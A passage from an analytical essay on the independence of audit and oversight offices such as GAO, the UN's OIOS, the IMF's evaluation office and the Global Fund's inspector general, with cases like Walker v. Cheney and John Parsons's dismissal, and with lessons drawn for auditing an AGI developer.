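Congress therefore could not give GAO the power to halt a dangerous training run at a government AGI project. It could have GAO report before the run began and make the project's funding depend on a later vote, but Congress would then have to act in time. A private company's board does not face this limit, and could give the head of audit both the power to delay a release for two weeks and protection from dismissal.

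### Walker v. Cheney

An auditor outside the organization has to ask for its files. In 2001 GAO asked Vice President Dick Cheney for information about the energy policy task force he chaired, including who had taken part. Cheney refused. A statute entitled GAO to government records and allowed it to sue for them, and Comptroller General David Walker did so on 22 February 2002. GAO had never before sued a member of the executive branch for records.

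On 9 December Judge John Bates dismissed the case without deciding whether Cheney had to hand anything over. He held that Walker lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue in federal court. Walker had lost nothing personally, and though Congress might have, neither house had authorized the suit and no committee had subpoenaed the records. "No court has ever before granted what the comptroller general seeks," Bates wrote, according to CBS News' *Judge Cans GAO Lawsuit Against Veep*.

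*Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO's Lawsuit*, a critique on a House committee's website, replied that by this reasoning the head of the Environmental Protection Agency could not sue polluters, because that official's interest is just as institutional as GAO's. The comparison is not quite fair, because enforcing the law against polluters is the executive's ordinary work, whereas Walker was asking a court to take Congress's side against the vice president. The critique is more persuasive about the result, which left GAO with a legal right to the records but no way to enforce it.

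Walker announced on 7 February 2003 that he would not appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* warned that the decision could significantly limit GAO's leverage over the executive. The trial judge's ruling did not bind other courts, but every agency that refused GAO afterwards knew that GAO had sued once and lost. Congress has since removed some obstacles to access. In 2017, for example, it provided that nothing in the Social Security Act limits GAO's right to records. These changes do not help GAO establish standing to sue, which the Constitution requires.

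An inspector general would also have had trouble getting records from Cheney, but inspectors general don't usually have to request records from outside the branch they audit. A legislature that wants its own auditor to oversee an AGI developer should settle access before there is a dispute. It could make the developer's license or funding conditional on giving the auditor's staff ongoing access to test results and training records. If the developer cut them off, it would lose the license or funding, and no one would have to prove standing in court to restore access.

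### The dispute over withheld money

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the president's power to refuse to spend money that Congress has approved. He may propose to cancel some of it and hold that money back for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. If Congress does not agree, he must release it. In a "pocket rescission", he sends the proposal so close to the end of the fiscal year on 30 September that the money expires before the 45 days are up.

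GAO reviews these proposals and reports to Congress on whether the withholding is legal. It has repeatedly found that the Trump administration broke the 1974 law. In September 2026 it said that a pocket rescission of $810 million was illegal (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). Russell Vought, the White House budget director, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan". The administration also argues that GAO has no authority over the executive because it is part of the legislature. This is partly right, since GAO cannot order the executive to release money, but Congress did give it the job of saying when the law requires release.

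GAO is sometimes fast enough. President Trump sent Congress a message about withheld funds on 25 September 2026, and GAO published its review of that message, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, four days later, one day before the fiscal year ended.

GAO has again had trouble getting information from an agency it audits. In July 2025 it found that the health department had illegally held back money for Head Start, a preschool program. The department had not fully answered GAO's questions, so GAO relied partly on public spending data, which were enough to show that payments had fallen. An AGI developer publishes much less about its safety tests than the government does about its spending, so an auditor without access would have little else to go on.

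The 1974 law also lets the Comptroller General sue to have money released. Before 2025, GAO had used this power only once, in 1975, and it dropped the case when the government released the money. The power may not survive a legal challenge, because suing in the government's name is an executive power under *Slaughter*, and under *Bowsher* an official whom Congress can remove cannot hold executive powers. But the power has become more important since September 2025, when the Supreme Court indicated that private groups probably could not sue to enforce the law themselves.

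GAO's place in the legislative branch has still protected it from much of what happened to the inspectors general. The White House could not cut off its email. When the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, tried to send staff to GAO in May 2025, GAO refused, saying it was not part of the executive branch.

The weak point of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) was Congress. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget from about $812 million to $415 million. The Senate did not agree, and GAO kept its funding. But a legislature controlled by the president's party may not want its auditor to embarrass him, and it has more lawful ways to weaken the auditor than he does.

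### After Gene Dodaro

Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended on 29 December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer, became acting head the next day. Dodaro, not Trump, chose her. By law, when the posts of Comptroller General and deputy are both vacant, an official whom the Comptroller General has designated takes over. GAO's *Orice W. Brown Biography* (2026) says she will serve until the Senate confirms a successor.

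This rule is much better than the one for inspectors general, which lets the president pick a temporary replacement when there is a vacancy. Under Brown, GAO continued to find against the administration. The rule's flaw is that an acting head may hope for the permanent job, and the president decides whom to nominate. A single term is supposed to remove that kind of hope, but Dodaro had it for more than two years as acting head of GAO before his appointment in 2010.

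The commission had worked fairly well in the past, though slowly. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, describes how it made its earlier recommendations. In 1981 it agreed on eight names, and President Reagan nominated one of them, Charles Bowsher. After Bowsher's term ended in 1996, the commission's Republicans and Democrats could not agree and sent President Clinton separate lists. Clinton nominated Walker, who was on both lists and on Clinton's own. After Walker resigned in 2008, the commission interviewed about 20 people over two years before the parties again sent separate lists to President Obama, who nominated Dodaro. According to an opinion article by Walker in The Hill, the Senate confirmed all three nominees by unanimous consent.

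In November 2026, after Democrats had won control of the next Congress, Republican leaders skipped the commission. Their committee staff asked some Democratic offices on a Wednesday afternoon to send suggestions by eight the next morning. The committee's chair, Rand Paul, said that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that last time each party had simply submitted its own list. The parties did submit separate lists in 2010, but only after two years of applications and interviews.

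On 16 November Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management at the White House budget office. Ueland has a lot of relevant experience, including four years running the Republican staff of the Senate Budget Committee. At his hearing he promised to oversee the administration and said "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse 2026). But he would be judging decisions that his own office had made, possibly with his help, which would count as a self-review threat under GAO's standards for other auditors.

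The committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, then refused to let the Senate confirm him in a group with other nominees. Tillis called him honorable but doubted his independence. Boggioni's *Trump GOP foe throws up major roadblock to key presidential appointee* quotes Tillis as saying "I just can’t imagine that he could withstand the pressure" from the people who put him there. Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026) described the nomination as still stalled on 4 December. Republicans could give Ueland a separate vote, but they had little time left. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who takes over the committee in January, plans to look for somebody both parties can support.

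The statute required Congress to form a commission but set no consequence for failing to do so. GAO's *Comptroller General* describes the president as choosing from the commission's names, but the law does not expressly require this. A stronger rule would make an appointment invalid unless the nominee was on the list and had received votes from at least some members of each party. The British chair's veto has a similar effect, but one person holds it.

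A long term makes a bad appointment worse. If the Senate confirmed Ueland in December 2026, his term would run until December 2041, and the same protections that kept Trump from dismissing Dodaro would also constrain the next president. This is the main objection in the Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland's Nomination as GAO Head* (2026).

But an auditor with a secure 15-year term and no chance of reappointment no longer needs the president, and may act in ways the president did not expect. Whether this happens often is partly an empirical question, on which there is some evidence.

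### Do independent audit offices work better?

In the broadest comparison, *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?*, Blume and Voigt (2011) examined national audit offices in up to 40 countries. They tested whether an office's independence, mandate and organization were associated with public finances, corruption, government effectiveness or productivity. Independence had no clear effect on any of these. The only fairly clear finding was that people perceived more corruption in countries whose audit office was organized as a court.

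Independence may still be useful despite these findings. Forty countries is a small sample, and an audit office has only a minor influence on national productivity. Countries with bad corruption may adopt strict audit laws because of it, which would hide any benefit. Many countries with audit courts inherited them along with the rest of their legal system, so the courts may not be to blame. The study also had to measure independence largely by formal rules, and by that measure GAO was as independent in November 2026, when Congress's leaders ignored the commission, as it had been in 1981.

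Each Brazilian state has an audit court whose members have roughly the job security of judges. Governors and legislatures choose some members quite freely and must choose others from the court's professional staff. *Can Politicians Police Themselves?* (Hidalgo, Canello and Lima-de-Oliveira, 2016) compares the decisions of members of one such court, which assigned cases to them at random. Members whom politicians had chosen freely punished lawbreaking politicians less often than career officials did, particularly politicians from their own party. Even members who had to come from the professional staff showed some bias if a politician had chosen them.

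Secure tenure did not remove the bias, which weakens the hope that an auditor with a safe job will be tough on the person who appointed her. Brazilian audit courts differ from GAO in many ways, and going easy on a mayor is different from going easy on a president, but the random assignment makes this better evidence than any comparison of countries. It suggests that a sole AGI developer's auditor should not owe her appointment to the chief executive, however secure the job is afterwards.

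Auditors who belong to the executive can still do good work. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In some villages, chosen at random, the government's audit agency raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to 100%, and unexplained spending fell by about eight percentage points. The auditors worked for the central government, but their independence from the president hardly mattered because they were checking village officials, who had no power over them.

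### The cost of distance

GAO has about 3,000 employees to audit the whole federal government. They may know a department well after auditing it for years, but they do not sit in its meetings and are less likely than its inspector general to hear of problems early.

GAO also depends on others to act. Agencies typically carry out about three-quarters of its recommendations within four years, which is impressive for an office that cannot order anything, but four years is a very long time in AI. Agencies will also readily fix their accounting software on GAO's advice, while the recommendations they ignore are likely to involve matters their leaders care about.

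A legislature's auditor would face both problems at a sole AGI developer. It could still do some things that an insider could not do safely, such as checking a sample of the internal auditor's work, reporting publicly that the developer had dismissed that person, and taking over the unfinished audits. To do so, it would need the internal auditor's working papers and a few employees inside the developer who already knew the organization.

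## Oversight offices in international organizations

National courts do not supervise the United Nations, the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Member governments have given these bodies legal immunities, mainly so that no single country can control them through its judges. Ordinary courts often will not hear complaints against such bodies. A non-profit sued the Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, for defamation over a 2021 report by the Fund's inspector general on grants in Pakistan. A South African high court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to Devex's *South Africa court dismisses Global Fund case but NGO aims to appeal*.

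Employees have the same difficulty. Because of its immunities, the Global Fund has to provide its own system for staff disputes. The Fund's *Internal Justice Mechanisms* assesses that system. An auditor dismissed by such an organization must usually complain first to the employer and then to an international tribunal.

An AGI developer that no regulator could effectively control would be in a similar position to these international organizations. Many governments also share control of the organizations, as they would of an AGI consortium. The comparison is weaker on funding, because the UN and the Global Fund depend on contributions that governments can withhold, while a successful AGI developer might not need any.

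### Audit, investigation and evaluation

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) conducts audits, investigations and evaluations, which other organizations often divide between offices. It sends the results of its investigations to the Secretary-General, who decides on any discipline. Its evaluators assess whether a program works and whether its methods still make sense, which has little in common with evaluating an AI model. In a vaccination program, an auditor might check that the clinics received the vaccines they had paid for, an investigator might find out who forged the receipts, and an evaluator might check whether fewer children caught measles.

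The World Bank's integrity unit mainly investigates fraud and corruption, and the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office only evaluates. Investigators usually make more dangerous enemies, because they can end particular people's careers, while an evaluator tends to criticize policies that many people supported. Yet in 2007 the World Bank's investigators seem to have had the weakest protection of the three offices, when the risks of their work would suggest they'd have the strongest.

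### Three designs

| | UN oversight office | World Bank integrity unit, as the 2007 review proposed | IMF evaluation office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | Secretary-General, with the General Assembly's approval | The Bank's president | Executive Board |
| Term | Five years, once | No fixed term among the main proposals | Six years, once, with up to one extra year in exceptional circumstances |
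| Who can remove the head | Secretary-General, only for cause and with the Assembly's approval | No limit on removal among the main proposals | Executive Board, at any time |
| Who funds the office | The Assembly, on the Secretary-General's proposal | No separate budget among the main proposals | Executive Board, on the director's proposal |
| Who receives reports | Secretary-General and Assembly | The president, with a stronger link to the board's audit committee | Executive Board |
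| What the public sees | Reports go to the Assembly, with exceptions for confidentiality | Final reports, if the president agrees | Nearly all reports, unless the Board objects |

The UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, created the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) in July 1994 by resolution 48/218 B. *Programme budget implications of the draft resolution* (United Nations, 1994) sets out the main terms. The Secretary-General must consult governments before choosing the head, and should normally avoid appointing two citizens of the same country in a row. This makes it harder for any government to treat the post as its own.

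The removal rule is unusually strong because it requires both cause and the approval of a body the Secretary-General does not control. The other rules leave him a good deal of power. The office sends him its budget request, and he decides what to propose to the Assembly. The July draft gave the office "independence" under his authority, which the final text narrowed to "operational independence".

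The power to hire staff has a weaker basis than the protection from removal. The United Nations' *Establishment of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (1994), a bulletin that the Secretary-General issued to put the resolution into effect, gives the head of OIOS powers of appointment similar to those he delegates to the heads of UN funds and programs. A note at the end shows that he added this provision himself and did not take it from the resolution, so a later Secretary-General could presumably change it without asking the Assembly.

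The director of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office answers to the Executive Board, whose members represent the member countries. Under the office's *Terms of Reference*, the director prepares a budget outside management's budget process, and most of the full-time staff must come from outside the IMF. The office has a right to information from management and staff, except for legally privileged material. The director can never join the IMF's regular staff afterwards, and so has no reason to seek a job from the people being evaluated.

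The rule is looser for the director's employees. Those who came from the IMF's staff may return to their old posts, or equivalent ones, if they leave the office within six years. The right to return attracts people who know the institution and gives them somewhere to go if the work becomes unpleasant. But an economist who criticizes her old department may be working for it again two years later.

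The director has a six-year term, but the Board may end the appointment at any time without showing cause. The office is also supposed to avoid interfering with current operations. That restriction is reasonable for a body that studies old lending programs, but an AGI developer could not rely on an office that examined a dangerous training run only after it had finished.

### The World Bank's investigators

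The World Bank set up its integrity unit in 2001. IFR's *IMF/World Bank 2007* (2007) reports that some employees resisted the unit's inquiries, and that the resistance grew in 2006, when Paul Wolfowitz, then the Bank's president, put Suzanne Rich Folsom in charge. Folsom was a counsellor who was closely connected to the Republican Party in the United States. In 2007 a panel of six outsiders under Paul Volcker, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the unit.

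The Independent Review Panel (2007) found the investigators competent and their procedures generally fair, but also found friction with the rest of the Bank and no clear system for acting on their findings. It recommended that the head of the unit keep reporting to the president but hold the higher rank of vice president, and that a small board of outside experts monitor the unit's work and help protect it from political pressure. The panel also proposed that one of the Bank's managing directors be accountable for the response to each finding, and that the unit stop investigating staff misconduct unrelated to fraud or corruption.

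The panel strongly urged the Bank to publish investigation reports but left the final decision to the president (*Volcker Report Urges More Transparency at World Bank*, 2007). In January 2008 the Bank said it intended to carry out all the recommendations (World Bank, 2008).

Higher rank helps an investigator question senior managers, but it does little when the inquiry reaches the president. The outside experts could advise and complain, but the panel did not propose letting them vote on whether the head of the unit kept the job.

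The unit's staff also may not have spoken freely to the panel. A whistleblower-protection group alleged that Folsom regularly learned which of her employees had talked to the reviewers and what they had said. The group based this on accounts published by the Bank's own staff tribunal, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank’s anti-corruption “charade”* (2010). If this is true, the panel's praise for the unit is less reliable than it appears. Anyone who reviews an audit office needs a way to interview its junior staff without their boss finding out.

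### The Ahlenius memorandum

Inga-Britt Ahlenius, a former auditor-general of Sweden, ran the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) for a full five-year term that ended in July 2010. On leaving, she sent Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon a confidential 50-page memorandum, which Lynch (2010) reported in the *Washington Post* a few days later. She accused Ban of undercutting her office's independence, obstructing her attempts to hire her own staff and trying to set up a rival investigations unit. According to Inter Press Service, she told Ban that instead of supporting internal oversight, "you have strived to control it which is to undermine its position."

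Ban told his senior advisers that he welcomed constructive criticism but regretted the leak of what was meant to be a tool for managers, according to UN News' *Ban says constructive criticism welcome as he reviews accusations in leaked UN memo* (2010). His chief of staff, Vijay Nambiar, wrote a seven-page rebuttal. Angela Kane, the head of management, told reporters that the memo contained many inaccuracies and was the "personal opinion of one person", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Leaked Internal Memo by Outgoing Under-Secretary-General* (2010). She said that it relied on a few selected examples, such as the hiring of directors, and ignored cases in which the UN had followed its procedures. She denied that Ban had tried to create a rival unit, saying that the idea had come from governments at a 2005 summit and that they had wanted OIOS to take part.

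Kane's answer about the rival unit is fair, but the idea could have weakened OIOS even though it began with governments. Her answer about hiring is less satisfying, because the top posts matter most to an investigations office, and good procedure elsewhere does not make up for a director's post that stays empty. The 1994 bulletin may have made this dispute likely. It gave the head of OIOS control over the office's staff, but as a power delegated by the Secretary-General, so both the head and the Secretary-General could believe that the final decision was theirs.

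Ahlenius also criticized much else in Ban's record, including the UN's declining influence. This made it easier for Ban's officials to treat the whole document as a personal attack.

Because she was protected from removal, she served her full term and could write what she liked at the end of it. Other senior advisers had mandates of only one year, which she also criticized, and few of them would have sent Ban such a memorandum. But she wrote it as she was leaving, too late to help her fill the posts that had stayed empty during her term. She also addressed it to Ban, the man she was accusing, and governments learned of it through a leak.

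The office's annual report is a better channel. The Secretary-General must pass it to the Assembly unchanged, though he may add comments. The office must list in the report any refusal of information and say whether it has enough resources. This helps only if the Assembly responds. The Assembly completed one of its periodic reviews of OIOS in March 2010, four months before the leak, and adopted the next resolution in the series in December 2014.

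The most recent review ended in April 2025, when the UN General Assembly (2025) restated that the head of OIOS serves a single five-year term and asked the Secretary-General to keep following the 1994 resolution in future appointments. The next review is due in the session that begins in September 2029. By then, a head who took office just after the 2025 review would have served more than four years of that term.

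### How the IMF missed the financial crisis

In January 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office completed a report on why the IMF had failed to warn of the financial crisis that began in 2007. The report, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues, 2011), examined the IMF's monitoring of the world economy from 2004 to 2007. In the foreword, the office says that the IMF was overconfident about large financial institutions and played down the risks of housing booms. It lists groupthink and "intellectual capture" among the causes. The second term means roughly that the IMF's economists had absorbed the outlook of the people they were supposed to monitor.

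The finding about self-censorship matters most for auditors. According to a summary in Berfrois, an online magazine, staff held back criticism of the countries with the largest shareholdings even when those governments did not openly pressure them. Staff thought that disagreeing with those governments could damage their careers, and they were sometimes in awe of the authorities' expertise. They were much less complacent about smaller rich countries.

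Control by many governments does not make staff equally free to criticize all of them. The US Treasury did not have to ask economists for a gentler report, because they could already guess what it would think.

The IMF (2011) published a staff response that disputed parts of the evaluation with specific objections that a reader can check. The staff said they had pointed out many of the weaknesses in the British and American economies but misjudged their importance to the whole system. They also said that a claim about the IMF's advice to India contradicted the evaluation office's own 2005 report. The managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, was more conciliatory, calling the failure to warn a "humbling fact", according to Institutional Investor's *Financial crisis post mortem*.

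The evaluators spoke much more freely than the cautious economists they studied. The report came out on 9 February, a month after its date, together with management's reaction. The office's design probably explains part of this freedom, particularly the director's single term and the presumption in favor of publishing.

But this was a fairly easy test. By 2011 it was widely known that the IMF had missed the crisis, and so many people had been wrong that the report threatened few of them individually. A 2006 report saying that American banks were in danger would have been a much harder test, but the office's mandate to stay out of current operations made such a report unlikely.

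The IMF's Board also commissions outsiders to evaluate the evaluation office. They finished reviews in 2006, 2013 and 2018, and the Board began a fourth in 2023 (IMF, *Terms of Reference for the Fourth External Evaluation*, 2023). The reviewers stressed that the office was well placed to help the Board oversee the institution. The managing director agreed but wanted the office to stay strictly at arm's length from the Board (IMF, *Statement by the Managing Director on the Fourth External Evaluation*). The Board conducts the monitoring of economies and approves the loans, so an office that grew too close to it would be evaluating the decisions of the body it answers to.

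The argument is right, although the managing director has an interest in it because a Board with less help from evaluators is easier to manage. An audit has to include the board if the board approves each major step, as an AGI developer's might.

### The dismissal of John Parsons

The Global Fund's inspector general reported to the board and was independent of the Secretariat, which runs the Fund from day to day. Auditors usually want this arrangement. Many of the board's members represented countries that received the Fund's grants. John Parsons, who had worked at Britain's National Audit Office and run internal oversight at two UN agencies, became inspector general in January 2008.

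Parsons's office found millions of dollars in losses from grants. After the Associated Press reported this in 2011, Germany, the European Commission and other donors temporarily withheld money, and the Fund reduced its spending, according to the Associated Press article *Multibillion-dollar health fund fires watchdog*. The board dismissed Parsons with immediate effect on 15 November 2012.

The Global Fund's board fired its inspector general, Parsons, and called his performance "unsatisfactory". It cited a performance review, an outside review of the audit function and a report from its own Audit and Ethics Committee, according to *Global Fund Board Fires Inspector General* (Kinyanjui, 2012). Parsons's relations with the Secretariat were usually strained, and some of the organizations he audited had criticized his work.

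Decosas (2012), who had worked for the office as a consultant since 2009, wrote in *The Right Diagnosis, but the Wrong Prescription* that it had hired consultants at the last minute because they were available, and published country audits without proper quality control. He said that some of its auditors did not understand how their job differed from an investigator's, and that recipients who might have discussed their weaknesses with an auditor treated every visit as a search for money to recover. He thought the Fund needed a new office as well as a new inspector general.

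Parsons's defenders believed he was dismissed for finding too much fraud. AIDS Healthcare Foundation's *AHF blasts Global Fund for hatchet job in firing inspector general* (2012) came out on the day of his dismissal. The Government Accountability Project, a group that defends whistleblowers, later made a more detailed case. The US Congress had made 15% of the American contribution, about $130 million, conditional on the secretary of state certifying that the inspector general worked without interference. According to documents the group obtained, Parsons was reluctant to confirm this in the summer of 2012 because he thought the chair of the audit committee, Graham Joscelyne, was interfering. After the board dismissed Parsons, the State Department gave the certification anyway.

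The group also reports that a committee member said Joscelyne had pressed members to support the dismissal. The president of the Institute of Internal Auditors said he had never seen a company use an outside quality review of an audit office as grounds for dismissing its head. Such a review judges the whole office. For example, the Global Fund's *IIA Quality Assessment* (2025) scored the Fund's audit unit against the 15 principles of the profession's standards.

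Parsons appealed to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff cases from many international bodies. In February 2016, more than three years after the dismissal, it ruled for him. His lawyer describes the judgment in the *Tips and Information Newsletter* (2016) of FICSA, a federation of international staff associations. By this account, the tribunal held that Joscelyne had no authority to give the board an oral report on Parsons's performance and had a conflict of interest because he was interfering with the inspector general's work. It also found the Fund's press release defamatory. Parsons received more than three years' pay and benefits, plus 150,000 Swiss francs.

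The tribunal found that the board had dismissed Parsons unlawfully, but this is not the total vindication his lawyer claims. Much of what Decosas says about the audits could still be true. The board may have had respectable reasons to replace him and still have used a bad process, led by somebody who should have stood aside.

The remedy came too late to protect the office. Parsons had been three and a half years from retirement when he lost his job. The auditor of the World Meteorological Organization, Maria Veiga, also lost her job after investigating a cash-for-votes scandal that implicated more than a dozen senior officials. She said she had refused an order from the organization's head to cover up her findings. The same tribunal awarded her $476,098 nearly four years after her dismissal, according to Fox News. The organization's members had meanwhile re-elected its head, who denied any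 wrongdoing.

### Where many governments help, and where they do not

Sharing control among many governments protects an auditor well against a single powerful opponent. Ban could not have dismissed Ahlenius summarily on his own authority. A government that disliked an IMF evaluation would have to persuade other directors on the Board to remove the evaluator.

An inspector general has much less protection when the organization's members have the same interest. The Global Fund's donors did not want voters to hear about stolen money, and its recipients did not want investigators. Both had reason to prefer a quieter inspector general, although they disagreed about much else. Congress may have made this worse by tying $130 million to whether Parsons, the inspector general, would vouch for his own independence. The Fund stood to lose that money if he refused, which gave its board more reason to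 pressure him. A donor could avoid this by sending its own people to check whether the auditor is free to work, so that the money does not depend on the auditor's signature.

Members may also rely on the same source of information. Suppose a board has 20 members, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly voting to dismiss a good auditor. If they judge independently, a majority will make this mistake in about one case in 60. If they all follow one committee's report, and the report is wrong 30% of the time, they will make it in 30% of cases, however many members the board has.

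Something like this may have happened to Parsons. Bernard Rivers, who wrote about the Fund for an independent newsletter, reported that Parsons had a few allies when he began defending himself to the board the evening before the vote, and none by the time he finished. His defense may have lost him those allies, but they had also heard the committee chair's unauthorized report. No member voted against the dismissal, so even a rule requiring a unanimous vote would not have saved him.

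A better safeguard would be to give the decision to a second body with its own source of information. The UN's rule is closer to this than the IMF's, since the Secretary-General must take his case to the Assembly. The Assembly could ask an outside panel to examine the evidence and hear the auditor before it voted. The 1994 resolution does not require this, and without it, the 190 or so governments might accept the Secretary-General's version.

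An oversight office's budget is harder to protect than its head's post, because budget cuts rarely have to single out the auditor. When the whole UN has to save, as it has in 2025 and 2026, the Secretary-General can propose that OIOS take its share of the cuts, and governments that want lower contributions have little reason to object. Devex reported that the Global Fund, also short of money, planned to cut $1.4 billion from grants it had already awarded. The Global Fund's *OIG Operational Progress Report* lists 63 full-time staff in the inspector general's office, and the *OIG Annual Report*, prepared for the next board meeting, lists 52. A smaller Fund may need fewer auditors, though grants that end in a hurry probably need more checking than usual.

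## Weakening an audit office without removing its head

Rules on appointment and dismissal protect only the head of an audit office. The number and difficulty of the audits the office can finish and publish depend on its staff, money, access to records and willingness to examine sensitive subjects. Management can reduce any of these without breaking a rule about the head's tenure.

President Trump did not dismiss Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, in 2025. But in March 2026 Cuffari wrote to Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office for several months, according to Pasternak. The department had revoked or refused access to at least eight databases, on subjects such as border crossings, airline passengers and the department's employees. One refusal was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications.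 A month earlier, the department's general counsel had asked for a list of the office's open audits and investigations and suggested that the secretary could shut investigations down.

The department had also delayed or denied the office's requests for information more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing "management preference", according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. The article draws on interviews with current and former employees of several audit offices. One GAO employee said that GAO had not started a couple of reviews because it expected to make no progress. Nobody outside will notice an audit that never began, whereas auditors who are refused information partway through can at least say so in their report. The Education Department's inspector general's office devoted a section of its review of the department's staff cuts to what the department withheld.

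### Empty posts and acting heads

Long vacancies are an old problem, and presidents of both parties have allowed them. GAO's *Inspectors General* (2018) found that 53 of 64 offices had at least one vacancy between 2007 and 2016, and that the time without a permanent head added up to as much as six years at a single office.

Piper reports in *Weakening the watchdogs*, an analysis for the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, that the share of inspector general posts requiring Senate confirmation that were vacant rose from 32% when Trump returned to office to more than 70% in spring 2026. The Senate had confirmed only eight of Trump's nominees by then, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget*.

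While the post is vacant, an acting inspector general runs the office. The usual worry is that acting inspectors general who want the permanent job will go easy on the people who can give it to them. One permanent inspector general told GAO that agency heads understand this and can delay filling the post to keep more control over the acting one.

GAO's survey only partly supports this worry. In 2017, GAO surveyed 52 permanent inspectors general, 50 of whom replied, and nine people who had been acting heads of offices where the top post was vacant for more than a year. It also surveyed a sample of 185 employees of such offices, 133 of whom replied.

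| Who answered | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent inspectors general | Is an acting head inherently less independent? | 13 | 30 |
| Permanent inspectors general | Does an acting head appear less independent? | 30 | 13 |
| Acting heads | Did being an acting head threaten your independence? | 1 | 8 |
| Employees (estimated) | Is an acting head inherently less independent? | 16% | 52% |

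Those who answered no to the first question mostly argued that acting heads have the same legal powers as permanent heads, that they are usually career auditors, and that independence depends on character. Two of the acting heads had removed the temptation by declining the permanent job or telling everyone they did not want it.

These answers deserve some weight because the respondents had seen acting heads at work. But few people will admit in a survey that self-interest swayed their own judgment, and an employee may not know which audits the acting head chose not to do. One employee thought that few acting heads set out to compromise their principles, "but many seem to wind up doing so."

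The survey is also old. In 2025 Trump replaced the acting inspectors general at five agencies. He replaced the Education Department's less than two weeks after she complained to Congress about access. An acting inspector general today has more reason to fear losing the job than those who answered GAO's survey in 2017.

An acting head who is fully independent may still run a weaker office. Two of the nine acting heads told GAO they had been reluctant to make changes that a successor could not easily undo, or to disrupt an office that might soon have to change again. An estimated 36% of employees said that having an acting head hurt morale, while about 10% said it helped. One permanent inspector general said that, before they arrived, the agency had not felt compelled to pay attention to the office's recommendations. But on most questions about planning and carrying out audits, at least half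 of employees saw no effect.

One inspector general suggested barring acting heads from the permanent post, which would end the conflict of interest. But a good deputy, who is often the best candidate, would have to choose between serving as acting head and seeking the permanent post.

### Appointees who share management's aims

A president can also weaken an audit office by filling the post with somebody who does not want to embarrass the agency. Pasternak cites a January 2026 count by Government Executive, which found that six of the eight inspectors general Trump had appointed since his return to office had held political or policy jobs in one of his administrations. At least three had worked for the head of the agency they now audit.

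One of the three is Cheryl Mason, who was a senior adviser to Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, until July 2025 and became the department's inspector general in August. Her employees told NOTUS that she repeatedly overruled career staff on what to publish. Drafts that NOTUS obtained show she cut sections on how a loss of primary care doctors was affecting the department's health system. She told staff the subject was outside the report's scope.

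Mason also ended the office's preliminary alerts, which had warned the public of especially alarming problems before an audit was complete. Two people said she did so after Collins's office complained that the alerts were distracting senior staff. Mason confirmed to NOTUS that she had ended them, and said they were burdensome and had little effect. She also confirmed that she now briefs Congress on a report only when it comes out, and only if members ask. Her predecessor's office had given a week's notice.

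She says her office is still independent and that she makes every final decision herself, though she passes Collins's concerns to her staff. She also says the job is not about "gotcha".

Most of the employees who criticized her were anonymous, and people who dislike a new boss are more likely to talk to reporters. But Mason confirmed several of the changes. Although any one of them could be a reasonable editorial decision, together they mean that Congress and the public learn less, and learn it later, about a department run by her former employer.

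NOTUS reports something similar at two other departments. At the Department of Labor, Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, dismissed the head of investigations almost as soon as he became inspector general, according to two people familiar with the matter. That official had been leading an inquiry into alleged misconduct by the labor secretary, who has since left. The office has not published its findings. D'Esposito's office did not respond to NOTUS. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the acting inspector general, Brian Harrison, told a joint meeting of his staff and the department's staff that Congress had meant inspectors general to be "the strong right arm of the secretary". A White House spokesperson called Trump's nominees highly qualified and said he was restoring integrity to the government.

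Congress gave inspectors general control over their own staff to protect them from the agencies they oversee. A loyal appointee can use that power to stop an investigation more quietly than the agency could. The Education Department's office moved a senior investigations official to a technology job, and she lost her law enforcement status as a result. An employee said the move left the office's agents worried about attracting attention. The office would not comment, and it may have had a good reason for the move.

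The administration has also placed political appointees who need no Senate confirmation inside these offices, a practice the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) calls unprecedented. Even without running the office, such an appointee could be useful to management just by knowing which investigations are open and whom they concern.

### Budgets and staff

For fiscal year 2027, Trump asked Congress to give the inspectors general of cabinet departments 12% less on average than they received in 2024. Piper found that the request would cut the Interior and Justice offices by 28% each and the Commerce office by 21%, but the Defense office by only 6% and the Health and Human Services office by 2%. The Senate had recently confirmed Trump's appointees to lead those last two offices. The five offices facing the deepest combined cuts in money and staff had no permanent head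 and no nominee.

This pattern looks deliberate to Piper. It could also arise because an office without a confirmed leader has nobody with enough authority to defend its budget, which would be another drawback of leaving the post empty.

Congress has so far refused to cut these offices' average budget, but the offices have shrunk anyway. The administration can pay staff to leave, lay them off or leave vacancies unfilled without a vote in Congress. By the end of May 2026, the average cabinet department's office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. The administration had not expected to reach that level until late 2027.

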